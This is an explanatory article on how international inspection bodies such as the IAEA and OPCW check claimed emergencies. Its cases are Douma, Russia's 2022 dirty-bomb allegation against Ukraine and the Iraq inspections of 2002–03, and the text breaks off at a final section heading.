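# International inspection bodies as neutral verifiers of claimed emergencies

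## How an inspection body checks a claimed emergency

An international inspection body is an organisation through which states check one another's promises, most often about weapons. Most of the work is routine, such as weighing cylinders of uranium or comparing a chemical plant's records with its stock. Occasionally a government tells the inspectors that an enemy has used poison gas or is secretly building a bomb, or that a new disease is spreading, and that the danger justifies war or emergency powers. Such an assertion is a claimed emergency, and companies and armed groups make them too. A verifier is a body that checks the claim and has no stake in the answer.

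Even an honest party's account of an emergency is hard to trust on its own, because that party usually holds the evidence and gains if others believe it. In a report on an alleged chemical attack in the Syrian city of Aleppo, the OPCW (2020), the organisation that polices the ban on chemical weapons, listed video and photographs from the Syrian authorities and samples that its inspectors collected at the Scientific Studies and Research Centre. That centre is a state institute long believed to be central to Syria's own weapons programme, according to Global Issues' *UN hails new era of cooperation over Syria’s chemical weapons stockpile* (2025). The samples may have been genuine, but outsiders could not tell that from the samples alone.

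Governments hide real emergencies too. *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* (Wasil, 2024) recounts that Iran ran a secret nuclear programme until Iranian whistleblowers exposed it. Syria declared its chemical weapons in 2013. Global Issues reported that 19 of the 26 issues inspectors raised with that declaration were still open in June 2025, although a new Syrian government was by then giving inspectors full access. A verifier therefore needs the means to find hidden emergencies as well as to check claimed ones.

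### The bodies that do the checking

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna dates from 1957. Its member states fund it through dues and voluntary contributions, and a Board of Governors drawn from them directs it. Its main inspection task is safeguards, a system of accounting and inspection that aims to detect diverted nuclear material and undeclared nuclear activity. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, puts its workload at about 3,000 verification activities a year across more than 1,300 facilities.

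The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague is much smaller, with about 100 inspectors by the same count. The Chemical Weapons Convention created it, the treaty's members fund it, and an Executive Council of those members directs its staff. According to WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025), the OPCW carries out routine inspections and can also conduct a "challenge inspection" on request and investigate an alleged use of chemical weapons.

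The United Nations also has its own investigators. The Security Council, the General Assembly, the Human Rights Council or the Secretary-General can set up a commission of inquiry or fact-finding mission for a single conflict, funded mostly from the UN budget. Chemical and biological attacks fall under a separate arrangement, the Secretary-General's Mechanism, which the General Assembly established in 1987. The Mechanism has no standing team. Governments nominate people and laboratories to a roster, which in July 2026 held 649 qualified experts and 102 laboratories, according to *The Secretary-General's Mechanism* (2026), the newsletter of UNODA, the UN disarmament office that maintains the Mechanism. Voluntary money from a few governments, including Canada and the United Kingdom, pays for much of the training.

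The World Health Organization (WHO) is the UN's specialised agency for health. Its member states govern it through the World Health Assembly and fund it through dues and voluntary contributions. Private donors also contribute. Unlike the weapons inspectorates, WHO also responds to the emergencies it assesses. The Indian defence institute IDSA (2026) describes a US$518 million plan for an outbreak that year, in which the affected countries led the work of WHO, the African Union's health agency and their partners. WHO therefore needs the goodwill of the governments whose reports it has to judge.

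All of these bodies answer to states, including states they may have to accuse. Andersson Sundén and colleagues nevertheless argue that findings from a neutral secretariat are harder to dismiss as politically motivated than findings from a rival's inspectors. That is plausible, but their data do not test it. They counted how often treaties use each type of inspector, which shows what states chose but not whose findings people believed.

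### Request and mandate

A check goes through the same steps whichever body does it: a request, a mandate, access, the collection of samples and testimony, laboratory analysis, a finding, a report to a political body, and that body's response. The case of Douma, a town near Damascus that rebels had held, shows nearly all of them. On 7 April 2018, reports spread that a chemical attack there had killed 40 to 70 people. Armed opposition groups blamed the Syrian government, which said that a rebel group's media wing had fabricated the incident.

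Someone must request an inspection or at least agree to one. Any UN member can request an investigation under the Secretary-General's Mechanism. According to PRIF (2026), a German peace research institute, the Secretary-General then decides without needing the Security Council's approval, but the state must provide sufficiently convincing evidence. In the Douma case, according to the OPCW's *Report of the Fact-Finding Mission Regarding the Incident of Alleged Use* (2019), staff first searched news sites, blogs and the pages of non-governmental organisations, and rated the allegation highly credible. On 10 April the OPCW told Syria that it intended to send a team, and Syria requested one the same day.

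Often nobody requests an inspection. The United States determined in 2024 that Russian forces had used chemical weapons against Ukrainian troops, and Wasil noted late that year that no official OPCW investigation had followed. Andersson Sundén and colleagues observe that states have tended not to use formal challenge inspections when a great power backs the suspect. A state can also make an accusation through its request, as when Syria formally asked the Douma team on 20 April to visit a warehouse that it said might hold chemicals for making chemical weapons.

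The mandate is the legal instruction that fixes what a verifier may ask, where it may go and what it may conclude. Above all it settles which questions the inspectors may answer, because an accusation that a government gassed a town contains three of them:

- Did it happen? Witnesses, bodies, hospital records and damage at the site bear on this.
- What was it? Chlorine, sarin and smoke from ordinary bombs can all leave people choking, and it takes chemistry and medicine to tell them apart.
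- Who did it? An answer to this is an attribution, and it may need flight records, munition parts or evidence about who gave orders.

Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. Disease can be especially difficult, since an outbreak may be obvious to every doctor in the region while no one knows whether its cause is natural or deliberate. UNODA led a conference panel on this problem in June 2026.

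The OPCW divides the work between two teams. Its Fact-Finding Mission (FFM) establishes whether chemical weapons were used in Syria, without naming the user. Its Investigation and Identification Team tries to identify the perpetrator, but only in incidents where the FFM has found use or likely use, as Global Issues' *Work still remains on Syria chemical weapons destruction, Security Council hears* (2021) explains. People who don't know about such a division can suspect a conspiracy. After the 2017 attack on the Syrian town of Khan Sheikhoun, both the FFM and the Joint Investigative Mechanism, a UN and OPCW body with the power to attribute attacks, produced reports. The journalist Peter Hitchens called them "rival" reports and suggested that someone had ordered the later one because the earlier was not damning enough. The website Al-Bab replied that he had misunderstood the process, since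 the FFM's job had never included naming a culprit.

Badly drafted mandates cause trouble before an investigation starts. A handbook for practitioners from HPCR, a Harvard programme on conflict research, describes ambiguous and one-sided mandates as recurring problems. A one-sided mandate directs investigators to examine only one party's conduct, which gives that party a reason to reject the findings.

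### Access and collection

Inspectors then have to reach the place. The IAEA has an unusually firm right to do so in states that have added an Additional Protocol to their basic safeguards agreement. This right, called complementary access, lets inspectors visit at short notice to check for undeclared nuclear material and activities. The IAEA normally gives at least 24 hours' notice, but it can cut this to two hours for a building on a site where its inspectors are already working (IAEA, 2022). The state can still object to an individual inspector, and it can ask for arrangements that protect commercial or weapons-related secrets, provided the inspectors can still do their job.

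UN commissions usually have less to rely on, and some governments have barred them outright. *Commissions of Inquiry and Fact-Finding Missions*, a manual from the UN human rights office, describes how such missions interviewed witnesses in neighbouring countries and drew on public material. They still reached conclusions without visiting the scene. In Douma, delay hampered the FFM, which first visited on 21 April, two weeks after the alleged attack, when the dead had already been buried. At one building, the Syrian escorts said they had no authority to force open locked flats.

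Inspectors have to protect what they collect and maintain a chain of custody, the unbroken record of who held a sample or file from collection to analysis. In Douma the team took soil, wood and concrete with its own equipment, then sealed each sample on camera in front of Syrian representatives. At the OPCW laboratory, staff opened the seals with a Syrian representative watching and divided the contents into split samples, which let several parties test the same material. Syria received some of these portions. A government that holds a portion can repeat the test if it doubts a laboratory's result.

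Chain of custody protects a sample only from the moment an inspector receives it. The Douma team also accepted samples that witnesses brought, and relied on the witnesses' word for where those samples had been before. Syria later objected that the team had collected biomedical samples without the knowledge of Syrian experts, as the OPCW (2019) records in its reply to Syria's comments. Having a government's experts present makes it harder for that government to claim the process was unfair, but it may also frighten witnesses into staying away.

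Investigators following the United Nations manual interview witnesses in private, let them talk freely before asking specific questions, and find out whether they saw an event or heard about it. Trauma can cause inconsistencies in testimony, so these do not prove that a witness is lying. Investigators generally look for two further independent and reliable sources for each piece of information, though one may be enough when the original source is strong. Documents can be planted, so the manual suggests asking a local person who knows the official formats to look for a missing stamp or a misplaced signature.

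### From the laboratory to a finding

A designated laboratory has passed an inspection body's proficiency tests and may analyse that body's samples. Any laboratory in a member state of the Chemical Weapons Convention can try to qualify, according to the OPCW's *Designated Laboratories*. In a notice, the OPCW (2026) counted 29 laboratories in 24 countries designated for environmental samples such as soil. There is a separate test for blood and other biomedical samples. A laboratory that performs badly receives no authentic samples while suspended and can lose its designation.

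Laboratory results can be ambiguous even when the laboratories are good. The OPCW's Douma team brought back 129 samples and sent 44 for analysis. The laboratories found no nerve agent, but they found trichlorophenol in the wood. This compound does not occur naturally in wood, and either chlorine gas or household bleach can produce it. To choose between them, the OPCW used its inspectors' observations from the site, where metal fittings in one flat had corroded and nothing showed the discoloration that bleach leaves.

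The standard of proof is how sure a verifier must be before it states a finding. Criminal courts convict only on proof beyond reasonable doubt. The Geneva Academy (2011) argued that commissions of inquiry should not use this test because they do not decide guilt, and the United Nations manual gives the same guidance. Some commissions, including the 2011 inquiry on Libya, have used the balance of probabilities, meaning that an event is more likely than not to have happened. More of them require only "reasonable grounds to believe". For the UN commission on Syria, this meant a reliable body of evidence, consistent with other information, indicating that an incident occurred. A UN team used a similar standard, "reasonable suspicion", in 2008 to map a decade of atrocities in the Democratic Republic of the Congo.

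The FFM found reasonable grounds that someone had used a toxic chemical as a weapon in Douma, and added that the chemical was "likely" chlorine. Politicians would overstate this finding by calling it proof of a chlorine attack, and would ignore what the "reasonable grounds" standard demands by calling it guesswork. Evidence can also fall short of that standard without ruling out an attack. In the Aleppo case, for example, the OPCW (2020) observed that the patients' symptoms were a general bodily response that many things could cause.

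### Showing that nothing happened

Inspectors may need only one good trace to confirm an event, provided they can exclude innocent explanations for it. To show that an event did not happen, or that a weapon does not exist, they have to search everywhere it could have left a trace and be confident they would have noticed one.

The IAEA attaches numbers to these two tasks. A false alarm is a conclusion that nuclear material is missing when none is, and the agency generally sets the probability of one at about 1%. The opposite error is to miss a real diversion. If its probability is β, the probability of detection is 1 − β, and inspectors commonly plan their sampling for a value of 0.2, 0.5 or 0.9. Suppose that a store holds N drums, that r of them are secretly empty, and that inspectors open n at random. The chance that they miss every empty drum is

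C(N − r, n) ÷ C(N, n),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. With 100 drums and five empty ones, inspectors who open 37 have a better than 90% chance of finding at least one. If only one drum is empty, they must open 90 to reach the same 90%. This assumes instruments that never err, and it assumes a list of drums. A country has no list of the places where it might hide a laboratory, which is why the IAEA wants complementary access as well as an audit.

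Inspectors who report that something is absent are most persuasive when they can say what was there instead. The OPCW found no sign of chemical weapons production at the Douma warehouse or at a second site that Syria suspected. Nearly all the chemicals were common ingredients of explosives, and neither site had the equipment or raw materials to make a nerve agent. The same mission confirmed one claimed emergency and rejected another that the host government had alleged.

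### Report and response

Inspectors report their findings to a political body rather than acting on them. The FFM reports to the OPCW's Director-General, who informs the Executive Council. The Director-General also sends the Security Council a monthly report on Syria through the UN Secretary-General (OPCW, 2024). Under the Secretary-General's Mechanism, the results go to all UN members, according to UNODA. The IAEA's Director General reports to the Board of Governors, which can refer a state to the Security Council.

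At that point the outcome depends on governments. After the IAEA reported Iran to the Security Council, the Council imposed sanctions. Negotiations then produced a nuclear deal that took effect in 2016, and the United States left it in 2018. Wasil writes that the OPCW suspended Syria's privileges in 2021, but that Russia, which supported Syria, blocked anything stricter in the Security Council.

Governments may also respond before inspectors reach a finding. Al-Bab notes that Western powers launched airstrikes in response to the reported attacks in both Khan Sheikhoun and Douma. The strikes over Douma came on 14 April 2018, a week before inspectors first entered the town. The OPCW published its final report on 1 March 2019.

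## Russia's 2022 dirty-bomb claim and the inspections in Ukraine

Russia alleged in 2022 that Ukraine was preparing a dirty bomb, an ordinary explosive laced with radioactive material. The blast from a dirty bomb, which the IAEA calls a radiological dispersal device, scatters the material and can contaminate a wide area, but is not a nuclear explosion. According to Kyiv Post, a dirty bomb is cheaper and easier to move than a nuclear weapon because it needs no highly refined uranium or plutonium. Inspectors were at work in Ukraine that October, a week after Russia took its accusation to the United Nations and before anything had exploded, whereas in Douma inspectors arrived a week after the airstrikes.

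### From the phone calls to the visits

Over the weekend of 22 and 23 October, the Russian defence minister, Sergei Shoigu, made the dirty-bomb claim in calls to his American, French, British and Turkish counterparts, according to Axios' *UN nuclear inspection finds no evidence for Russia's "dirty bomb" claim*. On Monday 24 October, his ministry said Ukraine's motive might be to frighten its own population, drive refugees into the European Union and make Russia look like a nuclear terrorist, according to The Citizen's *Russia calls up UNSC over Ukraine's dirty bomb*. That evening, Russia's UN ambassador, Vassily Nebenzia, sent the Secretary-General and the Security Council a letter about two nuclear sites in Ukraine.

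Ukraine denied the accusation and accused Russia in turn, so both governments were now claiming an emergency and blaming each other. President Zelensky said the same night that such a warning could mean only that "Russia has already prepared all this". The United States, Britain and France said in a joint statement that the Kremlin could be using a false claim as a pretext to escalate the war, as reported in The National Interest's *UN Inspectors Shoot Down Russia's 'Dirty Bomb' Claims*.

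Ukraine asked the IAEA for an inspection, and by 25 October the agency was preparing to send inspectors to both sites (World Nuclear News, *Ukraine invites IAEA inspectors to verify nuclear materials*, 2022). Russia raised its claim in a closed meeting of the Security Council that day. Afterwards its deputy ambassador, Dmitry Polyanskiy, told reporters that Russia was "quite satisfied because we raised the awareness". He added that he did not mind people saying Russia was crying wolf if nothing happened (Reuters, reposted by War News Updates, 2022).

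Interfax's *IAEA inspection finds no sign of unregistered nuclear activity* reports that Vladimir Putin himself called for an inspection at a foreign-policy conference on 27 October. Russia and Ukraine had now both publicly asked for the check, so the IAEA did not have to fight for access. But on the same day, Nebenzia warned the agency's Director General, Rafael Grossi, that Ukraine might be building the bomb at a site not on the inspectors' list, according to *IAEA Results of Samples' Examination Taken in Ukraine* (Shabbir, 2022), a story from the Russian state agency Sputnik. Russia was therefore preparing a response to a negative finding several days before the IAEA reported one.

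The inspections had begun by 31 October, and the agency announced on 3 November that they were over. Inspectors had visited three sites rather than two, all of which Russia had mentioned: Kyiv's Institute for Nuclear Research, a mining and processing plant in Zhovti Vody, and the Pivdennyi machine-building works in Dnipro. Laboratory results were still pending, but the IAEA (2022) reported "unfettered access" and, "based on the evaluation of the results available to date", no indications of undeclared nuclear activities or materials at the three sites.

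### What the inspectors did

The visits were complementary accesses, the short-notice checks that Ukraine has accepted since its Additional Protocol entered into force in 2006. The IAEA normally decides when to carry them out, but Ukraine's government requested all three of these.

Inspectors paid particular attention to hot cells and to shielded containers that could hold strong radioactive sources, according to the IAEA's *Nuclear Safety, Security and Safeguards in Ukraine* (2022), Grossi's 10 November report to the Board of Governors. A hot cell is a heavily shielded chamber for handling intensely radioactive objects from outside, usually with mechanical arms. Anyone moving a powerful source from its housing into a bomb would have good reason to use one, and would need a shielded container to keep the source in. The inspectors also measured radiation and collected environmental samples,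 which can reveal traces of material that has since been removed.

The laboratory results appear in the IAEA's *Nuclear Safety, Security and Safeguards in Ukraine* (2023), which the agency issued on 23 February 2023. They differ by site:

- In Kyiv the laboratories found only traces of nuclear materials and radioisotopes, consistent with earlier samples and with the work that the institute had declared.
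- In Zhovti Vody they found natural uranium and nothing else of interest, which is what one would expect at a plant that processes uranium ore.
- In Dnipro they found no nuclear or radioactive traces at all.

None of the samples contained high-explosive compounds, and the inspectors' portable instruments had detected only background levels of neutron and gamma radiation. The test for explosives matters because it shows that the IAEA, besides auditing uranium, had its laboratories look for the explosives that a dirty bomb uses to spread radioactive material.

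### How the finding grew in the retelling

Grossi reported only that there were no indications at three specified locations, pending the sample results. Others soon made broader claims, and one Ukrainian official had done so before the inspectors set out. On 27 October, Oleh Korikov, the acting head of Ukraine's nuclear regulator, said the IAEA had already refuted Russia's claim because an inspection a month earlier had found nothing (Media Center Ukraine, *IAEA refuted russians' fake about "dirty bomb"*, 2022). But Grossi said the earlier inspection had covered one of the two sites (World Nuclear News, *IAEA inspectors to be based in more Ukrainian sites*).

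The British delegation welcomed the finding as if it applied to the whole country. Its statement to the Board, the UK government's *Nuclear safety, security and safeguards in Ukraine* (2022), used the words "in Ukraine" where Grossi had written about three locations. The Board went further on 17 November, while the samples were still in the laboratory. It adopted a resolution, the IAEA's *The safety, security and safeguards implications of the situation in Ukraine* (2022), whose preamble welcomes Grossi's assessment as "thereby showing these allegations to be unfounded".

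According to Interfax's *IAEA Board of Governors passes resolution calling on Russia to withdraw* (2022), 24 of the Board's 35 members voted for the resolution. Russia and China voted against, seven members abstained and two did not vote. The count is a poor measure of how many governments believed the inspectors, because most of the resolution concerned Russia's occupation of the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant and demanded that its forces leave. India or South Africa may have abstained over those demands and still accepted everything Grossi reported about dirty bombs.

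Russia's mission in Vienna replied that the resolution was unprofessional, contained factual errors and went beyond the agency's mandate. The mission was complaining about the Board, which is a body of governments, although the Jerusalem Post (2022) presented this as an attack on the inspectors' conclusion. The complaint is a weak answer to the passage on dirty bombs, because the Board was responding to a report on safeguards visits that its own Director General had ordered under agreements Ukraine had signed. A fairer criticism is that the Board drew a conclusion its inspectors had not drawn, and did so early. The samples later supported Grossi's finding about the three sites, so the haste did no visible damage. But if one sample had contained an unexplained trace of caesium, the Board would have had to retract the word "unfounded" during a war.

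### What "no indications" at three sites proves

Inspectors in Iraq had also struggled to prove an absence before the 2003 war. Proving the absence of a dirty bomb is harder still, because the ingredients are common. Safeguards cover uranium, plutonium and thorium, but a dirty bomb can use an ordinary radioactive source, such as the caesium or cobalt in medical and industrial equipment. According to Grossi's November report, about 5,000 radioactive sources are in use in Ukraine, of which only a fraction fall into the agency's two most dangerous categories. The sources are in state institutes and in regulated private premises across the country. The IAEA added in February that it could not assess some of the sites that use such sources, because they were under Russian occupation or in areas of active fighting.

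Mikhail Ulyanov, Russia's envoy in Vienna, said in TASS's *Russia to wait for results of IAEA's samples taken in Ukraine* that two inspectors had spent a few hours on the visits. Ten days later he told Sputnik that they had spent at most eight hours at each site, that Ukraine had hundreds if not thousands of other facilities with radioactive materials, and that the IAEA did not deal with caesium, cobalt or strontium.

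The last of these objections is only partly right. The agency's legal authority for these visits came from nuclear safeguards, but the inspectors deliberately checked containers that could hold strong sources of any kind, and their gamma detectors would have responded to unshielded caesium or cobalt. Strontium is harder to detect because it gives off mainly beta radiation, which a container wall stops. A sealed source of any of the three may also leave no trace in samples if someone removes it intact before the visit, and Russia had named the first two sites a week before the inspectors arrived.

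A calculation shows how much each objection is worth. All the inputs here are invented. Suppose an observer gives a 20% chance, before the visits, that Ukraine has a dirty-bomb project. If the project exists, there is an 80% chance that it sits at the named sites, and inspectors who visit the right site have a 90% chance of detecting it. They would then find a real project with probability 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 and miss it with probability 0.28. If there is no project, assume that they always report nothing. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a project exists after a clean report is

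(0.2 × 0.28) ÷ (0.2 × 0.28 + 0.8) ≈ 0.065,

or about 6.5%. The visits have cut the observer's suspicion by two thirds. Now suppose that a real project would have only a 30% chance of being at the named sites. The inspectors would miss it with probability 1 − 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.73, and the same calculation gives about 15%. The observer has learned rather little.

Ulyanov's complaint about hours concerns whether inspectors could have missed something at the three sites, while his complaint about other facilities concerns whether the work was happening elsewhere. Because of that second possibility, even perfect detection at the three sites would leave the observer at about 15%, so another week in the hot cells would have been almost no use, and visiting more sites would have helped more. TASS's *Russia urges IAEA to continue 'dirty bomb'-related inspections* reports that Russia asked for such visits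 at the General Assembly on 9 November, while expressing respect for the agency's professional approach. The IAEA had already offered to do more checks. That month, perhaps by coincidence, its inspectors also reached the Kharkiv Institute of Physics and Technology for the first time since the invasion and carried out a complementary access there. They found no radiation above background levels and verified over 98% of the site's nuclear material. They could not reach the fuel in one research installation because the institute had no power to lift a five-tonne shield plug.

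Russia, however, had said it had specific information, and it had named places. If the claim is that Ukraine was building a bomb at those places, the chance that a real project would be there is 100% by definition, and the invented figures lower the observer's estimate that the claim is true from 20% to about 2.4%. The inspections were strong evidence against what Russia first alleged and much weaker evidence against the looser claim that Ukraine had a dirty bomb somewhere. Each time Russian officials pointed to other sites, they protected the looser claim but gave people less reason to trust their original information.

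People's conclusions also depend on what they believed before the inspections. Someone who was 90% sure of Ukraine's guilt and accepted the first set of figures would still be about 72% sure after the clean report, even with no bias against the inspectors.

### Whether the check changed anything

No dirty bomb exploded, and one reading is that the inspectors removed a pretext. Grossi explained in TASS's *IAEA finds no evidence of dirty bomb preparation in Ukraine* that the agency could not ignore the assertions because they came as "part of a narrative leading to the use of nuclear weapons". If Russia had meant to escalate and justify it by citing a Ukrainian plot, it would have had to contradict a recent finding by an agency whose visit Putin had requested. If it had meant to set off its own device and blame Ukraine, as some Ukrainian officials suspected according to The New Daily's *UN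 officials find no sign of Ukraine 'dirty bomb'* (2022), the finding would also have made that accusation less believable.

The dates make it hard to give the inspectors' findings much of the credit. On 25 October, Polyanskiy was already shrugging off the prospect that nothing would happen. In the last week of October, before the agency had any findings, Putin said that a nuclear strike on Ukraine made no sense for Russia. Ukraine had invited the inspectors before Putin spoke, so the expectation of an inspection could have had some effect, as could the public rejection of the claim by three nuclear-armed governments. Russia may also never have planned to act on the claim, and may have wanted mainly to alarm Western publics and slow the supply of weapons to Ukraine. In that case the accusation had served its purpose once it reached the front pages, and no inspection could undo that. The absence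 of an explosion fits all of these explanations about equally well.

There is firmer evidence that the inspections narrowed the dispute. Ulyanov called the IAEA "a credible organization" and environmental sampling its most important tool, and he said the samples would allow a more or less confident answer about the three sites. By that standard, the question was settled in February 2023. Russian Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov was more critical, saying there were "probably no grounds to be satisfied" with the agency's work. Russian officials have since continued to accuse Ukraine of planning dirty bombs, and new accusations can name sites that the inspectors' finding does not cover.

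No one checked Ukraine's counter-accusation either. Any device Russia was preparing would have been in Russia or in territory that Russian troops held. The closest thing to a check came after 28 October, when Ukraine complained to the IAEA that Russians were building an unknown structure at the Zaporizhzhia plant's spent-fuel store. An IAEA inspector already stationed there had received technical details of the work, whose stated aim was to improve the store's physical protection. The IAEA noted that it should have had formal notice of such changes in advance, but judged that its safeguards measures at the store were still adequate. Its permanent presence at the plant may have kept the suspicion from becoming another international alarm, and Grossi's report covered the matter in one paragraph.

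### The biological laboratories

Earlier in 2022 Russia had also accused Ukraine and the United States of running a military biological programme in Ukrainian laboratories. Both governments denied it. The United States had openly funded Ukrainian laboratories for years to make dangerous pathogens more secure and improve disease monitoring.

No international inspectorate could check Russia's claim that biological weapons were being developed in Ukraine. The Biological Weapons Convention bans developing and possessing such weapons but has no inspectorate, and the UN Secretary-General's Mechanism covers only their alleged use. Russia first called a consultative meeting of the convention's members, who heard both sides but reached no agreed conclusion. It then used the treaty's last resort, a complaint to the Security Council, and proposed that the Council set up a commission of its own members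 to investigate. The proposal failed in a vote in November 2022, the same month the IAEA reported on the three sites it had inspected.

Such a commission would have been a poor verifier because Russia, the accuser, and the United States, one of the accused, would both have sat on it. It is also unclear what its members could have looked for, since a laboratory that studies a dangerous pathogen to make vaccines may own much the same equipment and cultures as one that develops weapons. The IAEA's inspectors could compare what they found in Kyiv with years of declarations and earlier samples. No international body had a comparable record for the biological laboratories, so Russia could keep making the charge, and Ukraine had no report like Grossi's to answer it with.

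## Iraq in 2003 and Iran in 2025: findings that did not prevent war

In the months before the American-led invasion of Iraq in March 2003, two inspectorates searched the country for the weapons the invading governments gave as their reason for war. They could compare their results with years of earlier inspections, which nobody could do for Ukraine's biological laboratories. They found no nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, told the Security Council so before the fighting began, and asked for a few more months. In June 2025 Israel attacked Iran one day after the IAEA's Board had declared Iran in breach of its nuclear obligations, although the agency had no proof that Iran was making a bomb.

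### The search under resolution 1441

After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council required Iraq to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and any missile with a range over 150 kilometres. The IAEA was responsible for the nuclear work and a new body, the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM), for the rest, Hans Blix told the Iraq Inquiry (2010), Britain's official investigation of the war. Inspectors destroyed a great deal before they left in December 1998, just before American and British airstrikes. A year later the Council replaced UNSCOM with the United Nations Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC). Blix, a Swedish diplomat who had run the IAEA until 1997, came out of retirement to lead it, but Iraq refused to let his inspectors in for nearly three years.

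Iraq agreed to readmit inspectors in September 2002, under the threat of an American attack. On 8 November the Security Council unanimously adopted resolution 1441, which offered Iraq a "final opportunity" to disarm, according to the Arms Control Association's *Disarming Saddam*. Iraq had to declare all its weapons programmes and cooperate "immediately, unconditionally and actively", or face serious consequences. Inspectors could go anywhere without notice and interview Iraqis in private, even abroad. Council members later disagreed over whether using force required another vote.

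From 27 November 2002 until the inspectors withdrew on 18 March 2003, UNMOVIC carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites and the IAEA carried out 237 at 148, according to the Arms Control Association's *Inspectors' Accomplishments in Iraq, 2002-2003*. About a fifth of the sites were new to the inspectors. Iraq opened nearly all of them promptly, including presidential compounds and private homes, although at first it sent as many as five minders for each inspector. Interviews were harder to get than access to sites, and UNMOVIC interviewed only 14 of the 54 scientists it asked to see in private.

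### The aluminium tubes and the Niger documents

Mohamed ElBaradei, then the IAEA's Director General, gave the Council three main updates, which the agency published as *The Status of Nuclear Inspections in Iraq*. On 27 January he reported no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme, and said his inspectors should be able to give credible assurance of this "within the next few months".

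Much of the American case that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme concerned high-strength aluminium tubes that Iraq had tried to buy. American officials suspected that Iraq wanted them for centrifuges, the fast-spinning cylinders that enrich uranium. Iraq said it was copying a conventional rocket. In January the tubes seemed to the IAEA to fit Iraq's explanation, and they would not have suited centrifuges without modification. But Iraq had demanded very precise dimensions from its suppliers, and on 14 February the IAEA was still asking Iraq why.

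By 7 March the agency had concluded from design documents, purchasing records, committee minutes, samples and interviews that the tubes were probably not for centrifuges. Its team, which included specialists in centrifuge manufacturing, also judged that Iraq was very unlikely to have managed the redesign needed to use them that way. Iraqi engineers had set the original tolerances before 1987 by measuring a small number of imported rockets. Their copies worked badly, the project stalled for long periods, and successive committees changed the specification. The attempt to buy the tubes had still broken UN sanctions.

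Several governments had also given the IAEA documents that appeared to record a sale of uranium by Niger to Iraq between 1999 and 2001. The agency questioned Iraq and Niger, which both denied the sale, and then obtained genuine correspondence from several parts of Niger's government. Its staff compared the form, format, contents and signatures of the two sets of papers. On 7 March, ElBaradei told the Council that the documents were "not authentic", a conclusion outside experts shared. The IAEA's *Fifteenth Consolidated Report of the Director General* (2003) called them forged. It added that the forgery did not prove Iraq had never sought uranium, and the agency intended to keep investigating.

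ElBaradei reported that day that, overall, three months of intrusive inspections had produced "no evidence or plausible indication" of a revived nuclear weapons programme. The agency said in April that it had not had time to complete its review.

### The missing bombs and anthrax

Blix could not be so reassuring, mainly because UNMOVIC had inherited a long list of weapons and ingredients that Iraq had once possessed and could not account for. The IAEA, by contrast, had closed its list of disarmament issues in 1998.

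In *An Update on Inspection*, delivered on 27 January, Blix (2003) gave the Council a severe account of these gaps. An Iraqi air force document indicated that Iraq had dropped 13,000 chemical bombs in its war with Iran, but Iraq had declared that it used 19,500. The 6,500 bombs unaccounted for would have held about 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent. Iraq also said it had made about 8,500 litres of anthrax and destroyed it all in 1991, but it had no convincing evidence of the destruction. Blix saw strong indications that Iraq had made more and kept some. Iraq's new 12,000-page declaration left out a table showing the import of some 650 kilograms of bacterial growth medium, and the pages around the gap had been renumbered.

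Blix's tone had changed by 14 February. UNMOVIC had found no weapons of mass destruction, only a small number of empty chemical munitions. The 1,000 tonnes were still missing, but Blix (2003) warned in *Briefing of the Security Council, 14 February 2003* that one "must not jump to the conclusion that they exist". He did not rule it out. He also questioned some of the satellite evidence that US Secretary of State Colin Powell had shown the Council nine days earlier. Powell's analysts had concluded from two images that trucks were cleaning up a munitions depot before an inspection. Blix pointed out that the images were taken several weeks apart and that the movement could just as easily have been routine.

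*Oral introduction of the 12th quarterly report of UNMOVIC* (Blix, 2003), delivered on 7 March, reported that inspectors had found no sign of the mobile biological laboratories or underground factories that intelligence agencies had described. Iraq had so far destroyed 34 of its Al Samoud 2 missiles, which UNMOVIC had ruled illegal because they could exceed the permitted range. Blix said that resolving the remaining issues would take "not years, nor weeks, but months", even if Iraq helped. He presented a programme for that work to the Council on 19 March, the day after his inspectors left Iraq and the day the war began.

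### Sites named by intelligence services

Inspectors tested the American and British claims most directly by visiting sites that intelligence services had picked out. They checked about three dozen such sites, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Hans Blix says US and Britain relied on flawed information*. Blix said that only three yielded anything. The IAEA later reported that he listed the finds as a stash of nuclear documents, some missile boosters and several empty chemical warheads.

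He told the Los Angeles Times (2003) that the three finds "did not relate to weapons of mass destruction". That is a little generous to Iraq, since two of them obviously had some connection with such weapons, though they were remnants. The documents also became less alarming once the IAEA had read them. In January Blix had suspected that Iraq was hiding government papers in private homes, but the IAEA concluded that the documents appeared to be the scientist's own files and did not change its view of Iraq's old laser enrichment programme.

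According to the Iraq Inquiry, Britain gave UNMOVIC leads on 19 sites, of which inspectors visited seven, partly examined an eighth and surveyed a ninth with ground-penetrating radar. The other ten had not been examined when Britain went to war over Iraq's suspected weapons.

### The case for distrusting Iraq

The inspectors were right to doubt the intelligence. The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched the country after the invasion, concluded in 2004 that Iraq had no stockpiles of banned weapons and had ended its nuclear programme in 1991. It recovered only small numbers of old chemical munitions. It also concluded that Saddam Hussein had wanted to regain banned weapons once sanctions ended, and had let Iran believe he might still have some.

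It was reasonable to distrust Saddam Hussein's government in early 2003. Foreign governments had underestimated Iraq's weapons programmes before 1991, according to an analysis of the British inquiry in The Conversation, so officials had learned to fear that they were missing something. Iraq then hid its biological weapons programme from UNSCOM for four years, and spent the 1990s playing what Blix called a game of hide and seek. It later kept all inspectors out for four years. When they returned, they found that Iraq had tested its Al Samoud 2 missile to a range of 183 kilometres and had imported 380 missile engines in breach of sanctions. Blix said in February that he still tended to think Iraq was hiding weapons.

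These were stronger reasons to inspect Iraq, and to maintain the military threat that had brought about the inspections, than to stop inspecting. Iraq's cooperation was improving as the deadline approached, and Blix's reports about missiles showed that inspectors would expose violations they found.

### Why the findings were overridden

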